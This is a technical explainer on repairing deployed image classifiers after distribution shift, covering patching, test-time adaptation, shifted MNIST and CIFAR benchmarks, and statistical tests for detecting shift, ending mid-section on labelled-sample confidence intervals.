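# Repairing image classifiers after distribution shift without full retraining

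## What it means to repair a classifier whose data have changed

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and gives it one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels on a large collection of example images. The weights then stay fixed while the classifier is in use, but the data can change. Dust settles on a scanner, a technician remounts a camera at an angle, or a company redraws its product categories, and the classifier becomes less accurate.

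The owner of a classifier that has started to make mistakes can train a new network, but the old one often still gets a good deal right, and fixing the part that has gone wrong may be enough. Researchers have developed many such partial repairs. They suit different changes and need different data, so it helps to know how a classifier works and what has changed in the data before choosing one.

### From pixels to class scores

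Handwritten digits are a useful running example because the networks are small and anyone can check the answers. MNIST, the standard collection, holds 70,000 digits, each a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels. In *Towards Neural Network Patching*, Kauschke and Lehmann (2019) trained several networks on it, including a typical convolutional network. This network takes in the image as 784 numbers. Its first layer slides 32 filters, each three pixels by three, across the image, and each filter gives a high value wherever its pattern appears, such as a short diagonal stroke. The second layer applies 64 filters to the first layer's output, so it can respond to combinations of strokes, such as a corner or the end of a loop. A pooling layer then keeps only the largest value in each two-by-two block. The next layer reduces these values to 128 numbers, and the last turns those into ten scores, one per digit.

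The values that a layer passes on are its activations. If z stands for the 128 activations near the end, digit k gets the score s_k = w_k · z + b_k, where w_k and b_k are weights, and a final step called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

p̂(k | x) = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The classifier answers with the most probable digit. On 10,000 unaltered test digits this network was right 99.28% of the time.

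Early layers detect edges and corners, which nearly every picture contains, while later layers detect features specific to the task. A reasonable first guess is therefore that a change in the pixels requires repairing early layers and a change in the labels requires repairing later ones, though there are exceptions.

### Three things that can change

Call the trained network in use the base classifier, the data behind its training the source data, and the changed data it now meets the target data. Statisticians describe each body of data by a joint distribution p(x, y), the probability of meeting image x together with label y. It factors in two ways:

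p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Two surveys, *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) and *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), sort distribution shifts by which of these factors differs between source and target.

When the scanner glass gets dirty in a mail room that reads postcodes, the digits come out speckled and blurred. A speckled 7 is still a 7, so p(x) has changed but p(y | x) has not. This is called covariate shift in the literature, though "appearance shift" is a plainer name when the change is in how the same objects look.

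Next, the scanner is clean but the mail room takes on a new region whose postcodes contain many 1s. Each digit looks as it always did, so p(x | y) is the same and only p(y) has changed. This is class-frequency shift, also called label shift, and it can make the old classifier's probabilities badly wrong. For example, a certain sloppy stroke might appear equally often among 1s and among 7s. When both digits are equally common, the probability that the stroke is a 1 is 50%. When 1s become nine times as common as 7s, that probability rises to 90%, but the old classifier still puts it at 50%.

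Label remapping changes p(y | x), the label that belongs to a given image, but leaves the images alone. Researchers call this "concept shift". Kauschke and Fürnkranz (2018), in *Batchwise Patching of Classifiers*, built a test of it by swapping the labels of 2 and 4, and those of 3 and 5.

Real changes don't always fit one of these categories. Maharana and colleagues add conditional shift, in which p(x | y) changes while class frequencies stay the same, as would happen if everyone started putting a crossbar through their 7s. None of these definitions covers new classes, because they all assume that source and target share one list of labels. Orientation shift can fit more than one category. Turning digits upside down changes p(x), but it also changes the correct label for some images, since an upside-down 6 is a 9. Niu and colleagues note that changes in appearance and in class frequency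 often occur together in practice.

### What full retraining takes

Training a new network on enough new data would deal with any of these. But Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, note that retraining uses computing time and energy, takes up the hours of the experts who deploy and maintain the model, requires collecting and cleaning data, and adds the risk of putting an untried model into service. The computing involves more than one training run. *A Multi-Criteria Automated MLOps Pipeline for Cost-Effective Cloud-Based Classifier Retraining* (2025) also counts a search for good training settings, cross-validation (repeated training and testing on different slices of the data) and several rounds of evaluation.

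An owner may lack something that full retraining requires. Privacy rules can bar access to the source data, and an owner who bought the classifier may never have had them. Labels may arrive late or cost too much. Sometimes the model itself is the obstacle. Kauschke and Fürnkranz mention old systems that run in hardware, or whose makers have left and taken their knowledge with them.

Where retraining is possible, the question is whether it pays, and Regol and colleagues turn that into arithmetic. Over T periods, the total cost is

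cost = e N (α R + Σ_t error_t)

where N is the number of predictions per period, e the cost of one mistake, R the number of retrainings and error_t the error rate in period t of whichever model is then in use. The ratio α = c / (e N) compares the price c of one retraining with the cost of getting a whole period's predictions wrong. They prove that the best schedule never contains more than T − √(α / L) retrainings, where L is the most that one period's newer data can change the error rate. Say α is 1, newer data shift the error by at most one percentage point per period, and the owner plans ten periods ahead. Then √(1 / 0.01) is 10, the bound is zero, and retraining is a waste of money.

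That example describes slow drift. If the digits suddenly arrive upside down and L jumps to 0.7, the bound rises above 8 and rules out almost nothing. L is generally hard to estimate in advance, as Regol and colleagues admit, so the formula is more useful for deciding when to leave a model alone than when to retrain it. The formula also applies to partial repair, because its derivation doesn't require the new model to be trained from scratch. A repair that uses few resources is a retraining with a small c, and is worth doing for gains too small to justify full retraining.

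### What a repair can alter

The table follows the sorting in Niu and colleagues' survey, slightly simplified.

| What the repair alters | Digit example | What it typically needs | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input | Turn the digit upright or remove the speckles before the unchanged network reads it | A way to undo the change | Cleaning can remove strokes that matter |
| Normalisation statistics | Recompute the typical size of the activations on dirty scans | A batch of unlabelled target images | Small batches, or batches full of one digit |
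| Some layers | Retrain the early layers for blur or the last one for new labels | Access to the weights, often some labelled images | Retraining the wrong layers |
| An added network | Train a small network on the new digits and leave the old one frozen | Labelled target images | Too small for a large change, or called on for the wrong images |
| The outputs | Swap the scores for 2 and 4 | Labels, or an estimate of the new class frequencies | Cannot restore what earlier layers have lost |

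The normalisation row refers to layers, found in many networks, that rescale each activation a to γ (a − μ) / σ + β, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation recorded during training, and γ and β are weights. Dirty glass shifts the activations, so the recorded μ and σ no longer fit, and later layers receive values outside the range they were trained on. Measuring μ and σ again on target images can partly undo the damage without any labels. This repair applies only to networks that have such layers. Kauschke and Lehmann's small convolutional network has none, but their deeper residual network does.

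The survey also covers updates to the whole network, and external memories that store examples from the target data for later comparison. It recommends the smallest change that can capture the expected shift, and advises against large permanent updates when the feedback is poor. That seems right, but the owner can follow this advice only if they know what shift to expect. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) tested repairs on CLIP, a large model that matches images with text, and found that the preferred method depended on the kind of shift. Updates to normalisation layers worked much better on corrupted images than on natural shifts or fine-grained classes. CLIP is very different from a digit classifier, so the rankings may not carry over, but the choice of repair for a digit classifier probably also depends on the kind of shift.

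The choice of repair also depends on what the owner has available, most importantly labels. When 2 and 4 swap labels in the mail room, the images are exactly the same as before, so no method that uses only images can detect or fix the change. Label remapping needs labels or somebody who knows the new rule. Appearance shift does alter the images, and test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model during use from unlabelled target images, is mainly used for this kind of shift. Niu and colleagues also describe methods that need some feedback but not a full set of labels. Some ask a person to label only the most informative images, and others need only a "right" or "wrong" for each answer.

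Methods also differ in how much access they need to the source data. Some keep the labelled source images. Others keep only a summary, such as the average activations, and source-free methods use only the trained model and the incoming images. Methods that keep less are easier to use on somebody else's model, but it is harder to stop the model from drifting. Memory can also determine the choice of method on a small device. According to the survey, ViT-Base, a mid-sized image model, needs 832 MB for plain prediction and 5,165 MB for TENT, a well-known adaptation method that computes gradients (the directions in which to adjust the weights).

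### Forgetting

Any repair that changes existing weights can damage what already worked. Training on target images adjusts the same weights that recognise an upright 7, so a network retrained only on upside-down digits may get worse at recognising upright ones. This loss of accuracy on source data is called forgetting, or "catastrophic forgetting" in much of the literature, and it is why Kauschke and Lehmann leave the base classifier's weights unchanged. For test-time adaptation, Maharana and colleagues add that the model loses the behaviour its owner checked before deploying it. They discuss forgetting alongside error accumulation, in which a model without labels trains on its own predictions, including wrong ones, and each bad update makes the next prediction worse. How much forgetting matters depends on whether the source data will come back. It matters a lot if the shift comes from a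 dirty scanner that will soon be cleaned, but there is no value in remembering the old labels if 2 and 4 have swapped labels permanently. An added network is the easiest repair to undo, since removing it restores the original exactly. While it is in place, it can still cause errors on old-style images if the system sends them to the wrong network.

### From patching to test-time adaptation

Kauschke and Fürnkranz started in 2018 from the most restrictive case, a base classifier C₀ that nobody can open or change. All one can do is feed it images and collect its answers, with the true labels turning up in batches some time later. When a batch arrives, their method marks each example by whether C₀ got it wrong. It trains an error estimator E to predict those marks, and then trains a second classifier, the patch C₁, on the examples in the region where E expects errors. From then on

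P(x) = C₁(x) if E(x) = 1, and C₀(x) otherwise.

If there are several separate error regions, each gets its own patch. This approach assumes that C₀, which was trained on far more data, is still more accurate than the patches on inputs the change has not affected.

Their digit tests support this. The base classifier, estimator and patch were all random forests, which are collections of decision trees, and the system received a stream of 1,000 digits after the change. When the labels for 2 and 4 were swapped, and those for 3 and 5 were swapped, the unpatched classifier scored 59.7%. Four digits in ten had new labels, so a nearly perfect old classifier would score about 60%. The old classifier was therefore still right on almost all the digits the swap hadn't affected. Patching raised the score to 83.4%. The best rival method reached 43.7%, but the rivals had to learn from scratch, so the gap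 mostly reflects the value of starting with an old model.

Upside-down digits are harder because the old model classified only 24.6% of them correctly. Patching raised accuracy to 74.2% on the short stream. On a much longer stream of 140,000 digits, it finished at 91.4%, behind the 93.6% of an ensemble that kept updating its members on new data. When the old classifier loses most of its accuracy after the change and labels are plentiful, there is little point in patching it.

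Kauschke and Lehmann applied the idea to neural networks, where the patch can use the base classifier's inner activations as well as its predictions. Kauschke, Lehmann and Fürnkranz then published a conference paper, *Patching Deep Neural Networks for Nonstationary Environments* (2019), and Kauschke wrote a doctoral thesis, *Patching* (2019).

Much of the later work drops the assumption that labels will be available. Maharana and colleagues trace this work back to test-time training (2020). That method also trains the network on a side task, predicting which of four rotations was applied to an image, and then uses the same task to adjust the shared layers on unlabelled target images. TENT (2021) requires no change to training. It tunes the normalisation layers to make the network's predictions more confident, a technique known as entropy minimisation. CoTTA (2022) adapts to streams that keep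 changing, without resetting the model between changes, and many papers have followed it.

By 2026 the field was large enough that Niu and colleagues treated it as one branch of a wider subject, which also includes language models that use extra computation on hard questions. They find no general guarantee that adaptation without labels helps; each existing proof covers only particular objectives and kinds of data. Maharana and colleagues restrict their survey to covariate shift because most of the methods they review address only that. An owner whose labels have changed is therefore closer to the situation of 2018, waiting for the next labelled batch.

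## Building a shifted test from MNIST and similar datasets

To compare repairs fairly, a tester has to know what changed in the data and at which image. Owners of real classifiers rarely know either, so researchers often create a synthetic shift by altering a labelled dataset. MNIST is popular for this because small networks learn it quickly and most alterations take a few lines of code. Before any repair, a network may get 0% or 70% of the altered images right, and much of that difference comes from which images the tester picked and how the tester labelled them.

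### A stream with a known change point

The streams of Kauschke and Lehmann are a good model to copy. The procedure goes like this:

1. Put the images in order and cut the stream into equal batches. Kauschke and Lehmann always use 100 batches, so a stream of 70,000 digits has 700 per batch.
2. Train the base classifier on the first part of the stream, then leave it alone.
3. Let some unaltered images follow. The classifier has never seen them, so its score on them is its accuracy before the change.
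4. Alter every image from a chosen position onwards. That position is the change point.
5. For each later batch, have the model label all the images, then reveal the true labels and record the accuracy. Only then train the repair on that batch.

Step 5 is test-then-train scoring. Each image is first a test question and afterwards training material, so the tester doesn't need a separate test set. The mail room would work the same way if clerks corrected each day's misread postcodes in the evening. Write f_(t−1) for the model as it stands after batch t − 1. Its accuracy on the n images of batch t is

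A_t = (number of images in batch t with f_(t−1)(x) = y) / n

The first batch after the change point shows the damage before any repair has had target data to learn from.

### Five changes, applied to two datasets

Kauschke and Lehmann apply five kinds of change to MNIST and then to NIST, a larger collection of handprinted characters. They use the ten digits and 26 capital letters from NIST, which make 36 classes. The NIST images are 128 by 128 pixels and, unlike MNIST digits, are not aligned beforehand. In the table, "training" is the number of images used to train the base classifier, and "change" is the position of the change point.

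| Stream | Before the change | After the change | MNIST: training / change / total | NIST: training / change / total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flip | Upright characters | Characters mirrored both vertically and horizontally | 40k / 70k / 140k | 30k / 40k / 100k |
| rotate | Upright characters | Random angles, with a limit that grows to 180 degrees | 20k / 35k / 70k | 30k / 40k / 100k |
| appear | Digits 0–4 (NIST: A–Z) | Digits 5–9 join them (NIST: 0–9 join) | 15k / 20.4k / 50.4k or 57.2k | 20k / 28.6k / 88.6k |
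| remap | Digits 0–4 (NIST: 0–9) | Images of 5–9 with the labels 0–4 (NIST: A–J with the labels 0–9) | 20k / 35.7k / 70k | 20k / 28k / 55.8k |
| transfer | Digits 0–4 (NIST: 0–9) | Only 5–9, correctly labelled (NIST: only A–Z) | 20k / 35.7k / 70k | 20k / 30k / 80k |

Anyone rebuilding these streams will find a few contradictions in how Kauschke and Lehmann describe them. They give two totals for MNIST-appear, 57,200 and 50,400. They describe the rotation in NIST-rotate as starting at image 35,000, but list 40,000 in their tables. They describe NIST-transfer as 30,000 digits followed by 60,000 letters, which adds up to 90,000 images, but they list 80,000.

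MNIST-flip has 140,000 images and MNIST has 70,000, so digits must appear more than once. If the second half consists of upside-down copies of the first, the base classifier has trained on upright versions of some of them. This probably makes little difference for a network that can't read upside-down digits, but a tester can get a clean separation by dividing the images into training and target sets before altering any of them.

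The name "remap" is also a little misleading, because the base classifier in MNIST-remap was never trained on a 5, so the images change as well as their meaning. The label swap of Kauschke and Fürnkranz is a purer case of label remapping, since their base classifier had already been trained on the digits.

In one variant, Kauschke and Lehmann control the size of the damage by changing how many digits the base classifier is initially trained on, from just 0 and 1 up to 0–8. After the missing digits arrive, the unrepaired convolutional network scores 22.5% if it started with 0 and 1, and 88.8% if it started with 0–8. Another variant has two change points. Its digits are upright for 35,000 images, upside down for the next 20,000 and upright again for the last 15,000, which test forgetting.

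### Average accuracy, final accuracy and recovery time

Let c be the last batch before the change and T the last batch of the stream. Kauschke and Lehmann's two accuracy measures are

average accuracy = (A_(c+1) + … + A_T) / (T − c)

final accuracy = (A_(T−4) + … + A_T) / 5

Average accuracy and final accuracy can rank repairs differently because the average includes the early batches, when accuracy is still poor, while final accuracy covers only the last five. For example, a small patch may learn fast and then level off, while a large network may start slowly and end higher. *Strategies for Conceptual Change in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) similarly distinguishes the accuracy a network eventually reaches on a new task from the amount of training it needs to get there.

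Recovery time covers the second of these. It is the smallest number of batches k for which

A_(c+k) ≥ 0.9 × A*

where A* is a reference accuracy. Unfortunately Kauschke and Lehmann define the reference in two ways. In their list of measures it is the repaired model's own final accuracy. Later they use the base classifier's accuracy before the change. Suppose the base classifier scored 98% before the change and a poor repair levels off at 60%. By the first definition the repair has recovered once it reaches 54%, which it may do very quickly. By the second it needs 88.2% and never recovers.

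Their results fit the second definition better. They list no recovery time for any method on the rotate streams. The digits there turn only slightly at first, so every method should start above 90% of its own final accuracy, and the first definition would give a recovery time of about one batch. The second definition also seems more useful, because a classifier's owner wants the old accuracy back and gains little from reaching a low accuracy quickly.

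They define recovery time in images but report it in batches, and batch size differs between streams. Five batches contain 7,000 digits in MNIST-flip but about 2,500 in the shorter version of MNIST-appear. Recovery times can therefore be compared directly within a stream, but comparing them between streams requires converting them to images first.

Kauschke and Lehmann also rank the competing methods on each batch and average the ranks. This keeps one very hard stream from dominating a comparison, but it hides the size of the winner's lead.

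### What an unrepaired network still gets right

A repair has to beat the score of the untouched base classifier, which also helps to explain what kind of problem a stream poses. Kauschke and Lehmann measure this score for three networks: the small convolutional network, a fully connected network (each unit receives every value from the previous layer), and a residual network (a deeper convolutional network with shortcuts past some layers). On unaltered test digits, all three score about 99%. On unaltered NIST characters, the fully connected network scores 94.1% and the convolutional one 97.8%. After the change, the three networks' average accuracies are as follows.

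| Stream | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | MNIST, residual | NIST, fully connected | NIST, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flip | 29.6% | 35.6% | 39.3% | 14.1% | 17.7% |
| rotate | 48.1% | 49.8% | 51.5% | 31.8% | 39.1% |
| appear | 50.6% | 50.8% | 50.9% | 65.2% | 69.8% |
| remap | 39.7% | 32.7% | 32.2% | 13.4% | 11.5% |
| transfer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row follow from how the dataset is built. The network has an output for each of the ten digits, but after training on only 0–4 it never predicts 5–9, so it misclassifies every image when the shifted data contains only those digits. MNIST-transfer measures how well a repair can build new classes from the old network's features when all of its predictions are wrong. A method that decides which images to leave to the old network gains nothing from that decision here, because the old network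 classifies none of them correctly.

In MNIST-appear the network has also learned never to answer 5–9, but the old digits keep coming. Its accuracy after the change therefore can't exceed the share of old digits, and scores of 50.6% to 50.9% suggest that this share is about half. This helps decide between the two totals, 50,400 and 57,200 images. MNIST has about 35,700 digits from 0 to 4, which is why remap and transfer change at that position. If 20,400 of them come before the change in MNIST-appear, about 15,300 remain. They would make up 51% of the images after the change if the total is 50,400, but only 42% if it is 57,200. So the smaller total is probably right, unless the stream repeats some old digits.

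The same reasoning applies to NIST-appear. Letters make up 26 of the 36 classes, or 72%, and the convolutional network scores 69.8%. Both streams measure whether a repaired classifier can learn new classes without losing old ones it still needs.

The fully connected network's score of 29.6% on MNIST-flip is about what it would get by recognising only 0, 1 and 8. Mirroring an image both ways turns it by 180 degrees, which leaves these three digits looking much the same, and they make up about 31% of MNIST. A turned 6 looks like a 9 and a turned 9 looks like a 6, but both keep their old labels, so the network should get nearly all of them wrong. This explanation is inferred from the digits' shapes, since Kauschke and Lehmann don't break these scores down by digit. The convolutional and residual networks score above 31%, so they must also recognise some other turned digits, probably 2 and 5,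 which roughly keep their Z and S shapes.

Symmetry explains the results on NIST-flip less well. Ten of its 36 characters (0, 1, 8, H, I, N, O, S, X and Z) look roughly the same after a half-turn. If all classes are equally common, these make up 28% of the images, yet the two networks in the table score only 14.1% and 17.7%. One possible reason is that the characters are not aligned in their frames, so one that sits on the left moves to the right after the turn. A network may also rely on small asymmetries to tell an O from a 0.

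On MNIST-remap, the fully connected network scores 39.7%, while random guessing among five labels would score 20%. A separate set of five runs gave 42.0%, so a difference of about two points means little. Kauschke and Lehmann don't say which new digit takes which old label. If they paired the digits in order, 5 through 9 become 0 through 4, so 8 becomes 3 and 9 becomes 4. An 8 resembles a 3, and a 9 resembles a 4. Since 8s and 9s make up about 40% of the images from 5 to 9, a network that reads every 8 as a 3 and every 9 as a 4 would get about 40% right by luck.

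This too is an inference, but NIST-remap gives it some support. The letters B, D and I look like 8, 0 and 1, but pairing in order would label them 1, 3 and 8. Letters should rarely match their labels by chance, and both networks score close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten labels. The convolutional and residual networks' 32% on MNIST-remap would mean that they give many of the 8s and 9s some other label. Whatever the pairing was, the 39.7% doesn't show that the network had learned the new labels. Rebuilding the stream with 8 labelled 0 might give a much lower baseline accuracy.

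In MNIST-rotate, unlike the other four, the target data keep changing. Each batch has slightly larger angles than the one the repair was trained on, so the stream tests how well a repair keeps up with continuing shift. Even in the last five batches, with angles of up to 180 degrees, the fully connected network classifies 46.1% of the images correctly, presumably because some of the random angles leave a digit nearly upright and a 0 is readable at any angle.

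### MNIST-C, and another test with the same name

For changes in appearance, the usual choice is a set of standard image corruptions. Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, start from 31 ways of damaging a digit and keep 15. They set the strength of each one so that it hurts a network but a person can still read the digit. They also drop corruptions that look alike or cause similar losses in the networks they tried. The final set is:

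- **Camera faults:** shot noise, impulse noise, motion blur, shear, scaling, rotation and translation (a sideways or vertical shift)
- **Surroundings:** brightness, fog, glass blur and a stripe of inverted pixels down the middle
- **Marks and redrawing:** spatter, a dotted line, a zigzag line and Canny edges, which replace the digit with its detected outline

Each corruption changes the images in the MNIST test set but not their labels. To build a stream from a corruption, a tester puts clean digits before the change point and corrupted ones after it. Shear, scaling, rotation and translation alter a digit's geometry as well as its appearance, so a tester who wants a pure appearance shift should leave them out.

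Mu and Gilmer's simple convolutional network scores 99.22% on clean digits, and they report an average of 91.21% over the benchmark, counting the clean digits as a sixteenth entry. The 15 corruptions alone average 90.7%. Translation (56.3% accuracy) and Canny edges (67.2%) cause more than half of the errors on those 15, while accuracy under shot noise is 98.3%, close to the clean score. A repair could therefore raise the average a lot by handling translated digits better while doing nothing for blur, which is a good reason to report each corruption separately.

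The lost accuracy can be recovered because the corrupted images still contain enough information to identify the digits. When Mu and Gilmer continued training the network on a single corruption, it scored between 98.6% and 99.4% on that corruption. Training on the other 30 corruptions, without the one being tested, was far less reliable. Accuracy rose to 87.4% on translated digits but fell from 91.5% to 75.4% on striped digits. Mu and Gilmer conclude that nobody should train on the test corruptions when measuring robustness to unknown changes. A repair method may learn from its target data, but testers should still choose its settings using corruptions that don't count toward the final score.

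Mu and Gilmer also found that adversarial training, which trains a network on images with tiny changes chosen to fool it, made networks more than twice as error-prone on MNIST-C, although it had improved results on corrupted photographs in earlier work. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so a network can resist tiny changes by rounding each pixel to black or white. This rounding fails when the image is brightened, and one adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 10.4% on brightened digits.

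The name MNIST-C refers to two different test sets, so readers have to check which one a result uses. *RECAP* (Zhang, 2026) uses the name for a set made by applying 15 corruptions from ImageNet-C, a benchmark of corrupted photographs, to MNIST at five strengths. This set shares only six corruption names with the 2019 version: shot noise, impulse noise, glass blur, motion blur, fog and brightness. It doesn't include translation or Canny edges, the two most damaging corruptions in 2019.

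The scores have different baselines as well. Both works report relative corruption error, which for corruption c is

(E_c − E_clean) / (E_c,ref − E_clean,ref)

where E is an error rate and "ref" marks a reference network. Mu and Gilmer's reference is their simple convolutional network, and Zhang's is AlexNet, an older image classifier. The measure counts only the errors that a corruption adds. Zhang's method has the best average in its comparison, 34.1%, although it misreads 11.7% of clean digits. An owner would want to see the plain accuracy beside it.

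### Rotated, Permuted and Colored MNIST

Rotated MNIST turns every digit in a group by the same angle, for example 15 degrees in one group and 30 in the next. This shows the angle at which a network starts to fail, which is harder to see when the angles are random. Accuracy depends greatly on the strength of the rotation. Mu and Gilmer's network reaches 93.7% under mild rotation, whereas the convolutional network of Kauschke and Lehmann averages 49.8% on MNIST-rotate. Near 180 degrees, 6 and 9 become hard to tell apart, so a tester can drop one of them or accept that no repair will reach 100%.

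Permuted MNIST picks one random reordering of the 784 pixel positions and applies it to every image. People see only noise, but no information has gone. Let x be the image as a list of pixels, P the reordering and W the first-layer weights of a fully connected network. Replacing W with W Pᵀ gives

(W Pᵀ)(P x) = W x

and every later layer receives exactly what it did before. So the test isolates the wiring between pixels and features. A fully connected network needs a new first layer and nothing else. A convolutional network is worse off, since its small filters look for patterns among neighbouring pixels and the reordering has scattered the neighbours. MNIST-flip is a special case in which pixel i moves to position 783 − i, counting from zero. There neighbours stay together, so strokes remain strokes.

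Colored MNIST tests whether a network relies on a shortcut. A common version has two classes, 0–4 and 5–9, and reverses a quarter of the labels at random, so a network that reads the shapes perfectly is right only 75% of the time. The tester then prints each digit in red or green. In the source data the colour matches the label in 80% to 90% of cases, which makes colour a better clue than shape. In the target data it matches in only 10%. Only the link between colour and label differs between the two sets. A network that learned the colours drops to about 10% accuracy on the target data, while one that learned the shapes stays near 75%. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses Waterbirds, a photographic test of the same type. In its source data 95% of waterbirds appear against water, and in the target data each kind of bird appears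 equally often against water and land.

### CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-Flip

CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as ships, cats and lorries. It is harder than MNIST but still small enough for quick experiments. CIFAR-10-C adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital faults to these photographs at five levels of severity. Like most of MNIST-C, it changes only the appearance of the images.

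Researchers don't all use the same part of CIFAR-10-C. In their main experiments, Lee and colleagues test 14 corruptions at the highest severity and use 1,000 labelled corrupted images to repair the network. In a trial without labels, they average over ten corruptions, and the unrepaired network scores 67.8%. Results on CIFAR-10-C are comparable only when the list of corruptions, the severity and the number of target images all match.

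CIFAR-Flip, also from Lee and colleagues, changes each label y to 9 − y and, unlike MNIST-flip, does not turn the images. Label 0 becomes 9, for example, and label 1 becomes 8. Every label changes, because no whole number equals 9 minus itself. Any prediction that was correct before is therefore wrong now, and a perfect classifier would drop to 0% accuracy.

MNIST-transfer also gives 0% accuracy, but for a different reason: the network was not trained on the new digits and has learned never to predict them. In CIFAR-Flip, the network still separates the classes as well as before, and swapping the output weights for classes k and 9 − k fully restores its accuracy.

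## Finding out what has changed before altering the model

The owner of a deployed classifier usually has only new images and a suspicion that something is wrong. Comparing the new images with old ones is an easy first step because it needs no labels. Labelling a small random sample of the new images takes more work, but it can reveal changes that comparing images cannot.

### Comparing old and new images

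A two-sample test computes a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if source and target images come from the same distribution. If the p-value falls below a chosen limit, often 5%, the tester concludes that the distribution has changed. With a 5% limit, about 5% of tests on an unchanged stream will give a false alarm.

Testers usually reduce each image to a few numbers first. The base classifier already does this, because it turns every digit into ten probabilities. For each of the ten, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between source and target:

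Z = max_z |F_source(z) − F_target(z)|

where F(z) is the share of images whose probability for that digit is at most z. Ten tests give ten chances of a false alarm, so the limit for each drops to 0.05 / 10 = 0.005 (the Bonferroni correction). With 1,000 images on each side, a gap of about 0.08 in any of the ten is then enough for an alarm. With 100 on each side, the gap has to reach about 0.24.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the numbers at once. It uses a similarity k, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones:

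MMD² = average k within source + average k within target − 2 × average k between source and target

If nothing has changed, a source image resembles a target image as much as it resembles another source image, and the result is close to zero. To get a p-value, the tester shuffles the images between the two sets many times and counts how often the shuffled sets give a result at least as large.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019), in *Failing Loudly*, compared such tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They altered the target images in ten ways, including adding noise, changing the geometry and removing zeros, and tested samples of 10 to 10,000 images. Testing the classifier's probabilities one by one worked best overall, detecting 47% of the shifts with 100 images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. Testing raw pixels detected 36%, 54% and 72%. A network trained to tell source images from target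 images did badly on small samples, detecting 21% of the shifts with 100 images.

Detection depended heavily on the type of shift. With 100 images, the best method detected the strongest geometric changes 70% of the time but the removal of zeros only 7% of the time. Even with 10,000 images, it detected the weakest noise in only 10% of trials. Waiting for more images delays the alarm, but *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that larger batches generally helped, by amounts that varied with the model and the shift.

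Later work on medical images showed that the classifier's outputs are a poor guide to some appearance shifts. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, tested mammograms from a changed mix of scanners. With 250 exams, outputs revealed 25% of the shifts, while features from pretrained networks revealed at least 80%. For changes in how common a disease was, outputs did better. The most sensitive features came from networks trained without labels, even when the training images were ordinary photographs. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore run both tests and then try to identify the shift:

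1. Estimate the target's class frequencies from the classifier's probabilities.
2. Resample the source images to match those frequencies.
3. Compare the features again. If the difference has gone, attribute the shift to class frequencies.
4. If it remains, the appearance has changed. If the outputs differed before resampling but no longer do, class frequencies have changed too.

In the mail room, a surplus of 1s no longer shows up as a difference once the source sample contains equally many 1s, but the effect of a dirty scanner still does. With 1,000 images, this procedure correctly identified 95% of class-frequency shifts and 85% of mixed ones. With about 500 images, it identified 89% of the shifts due to scanners or image source. However, it can only select from these explanations, so it can't identify a change in the labels or a new class.

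### Alarms without harm

A sensitive test also detects changes that don't matter. Rabanser and colleagues detected a shift between MNIST's own training and test sets, apparently because the training 6s lean slightly further to the right. They also split COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects, by viewing angle. The tests clearly detected a difference between the two halves, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new angles.

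To see why this happens, let M be the set of image-label pairs that the classifier gets wrong. Its error rate is the probability of landing in M, so

change in error = p_target(M) − p_source(M)

A shift can change everything outside M without affecting this difference. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) gives this as the reason several standard detectors responded strongly to four tabular datasets even though accuracy hadn't fallen enough to count as harm.

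An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, since the model may not be what needs repair. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) separate changes in the population from faults in the system that prepares the data. They reproduce the observed change on labelled source data, then estimate the model's current performance and how much fixing the fault would recover. The mail room could do the same by adding similar speckles to its old labelled digits. If the speckles account for most of the lost accuracy, wiping the glass is a better repair than retraining.

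### Why swapped labels leave no trace in the images

Suppose the images stay the same but a permutation π changes every old label y to π(y). Then

p_target(x, y) = p_source(x, π⁻¹(y))

Summing over the labels gives the distribution of the images alone:

p_target(x) = Σ_y p_source(x, π⁻¹(y)) = Σ_k p_source(x, k) = p_source(x)

The middle step holds because π⁻¹(y) takes each label exactly once as y ranges over the labels. So n independent target images have the same joint distribution as n independent source images, p_source(x₁) × … × p_source(x_n).

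A detector without labels can use only those images, and their distribution is the same with or without the swap, so it must raise the alarm equally often in both cases. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, it will flag 5% of swaps, whether it has a hundred images or a billion. This holds for any detection rule, so a larger network or better features can't help.

The same argument applies to estimates of accuracy. Kauschke and Fürnkranz's label swap greatly reduced the classifier's accuracy, but any estimate based on images alone would have had the same distribution before and after. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) accordingly limits label-free detection to changes that involve p(x).

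Noise changes p(x). If independent noise with variance σ² is added to a pixel with variance v, the new variance is v + σ², so measuring the variance over enough images reveals even weak noise. Rabanser and colleagues had trouble detecting weak noise because of their sample size and choice of features, whereas a label swap cannot be detected from the images alone, even in principle.

Even when the images change, they may not show what happened to the labels. MNIST-remap and MNIST-transfer add the same new digits and differ only in how those digits are labelled, so checking the images alone gives the same result in both tests. The two need different repairs, and choosing the right one requires labels for the new digits.

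### Labelling a hundred images

The labelled sample should be a random draw from the images that arrived after the suspected change. If the classifier gets 60 out of 100 right, the usual 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) = 0.60 ± 0.096

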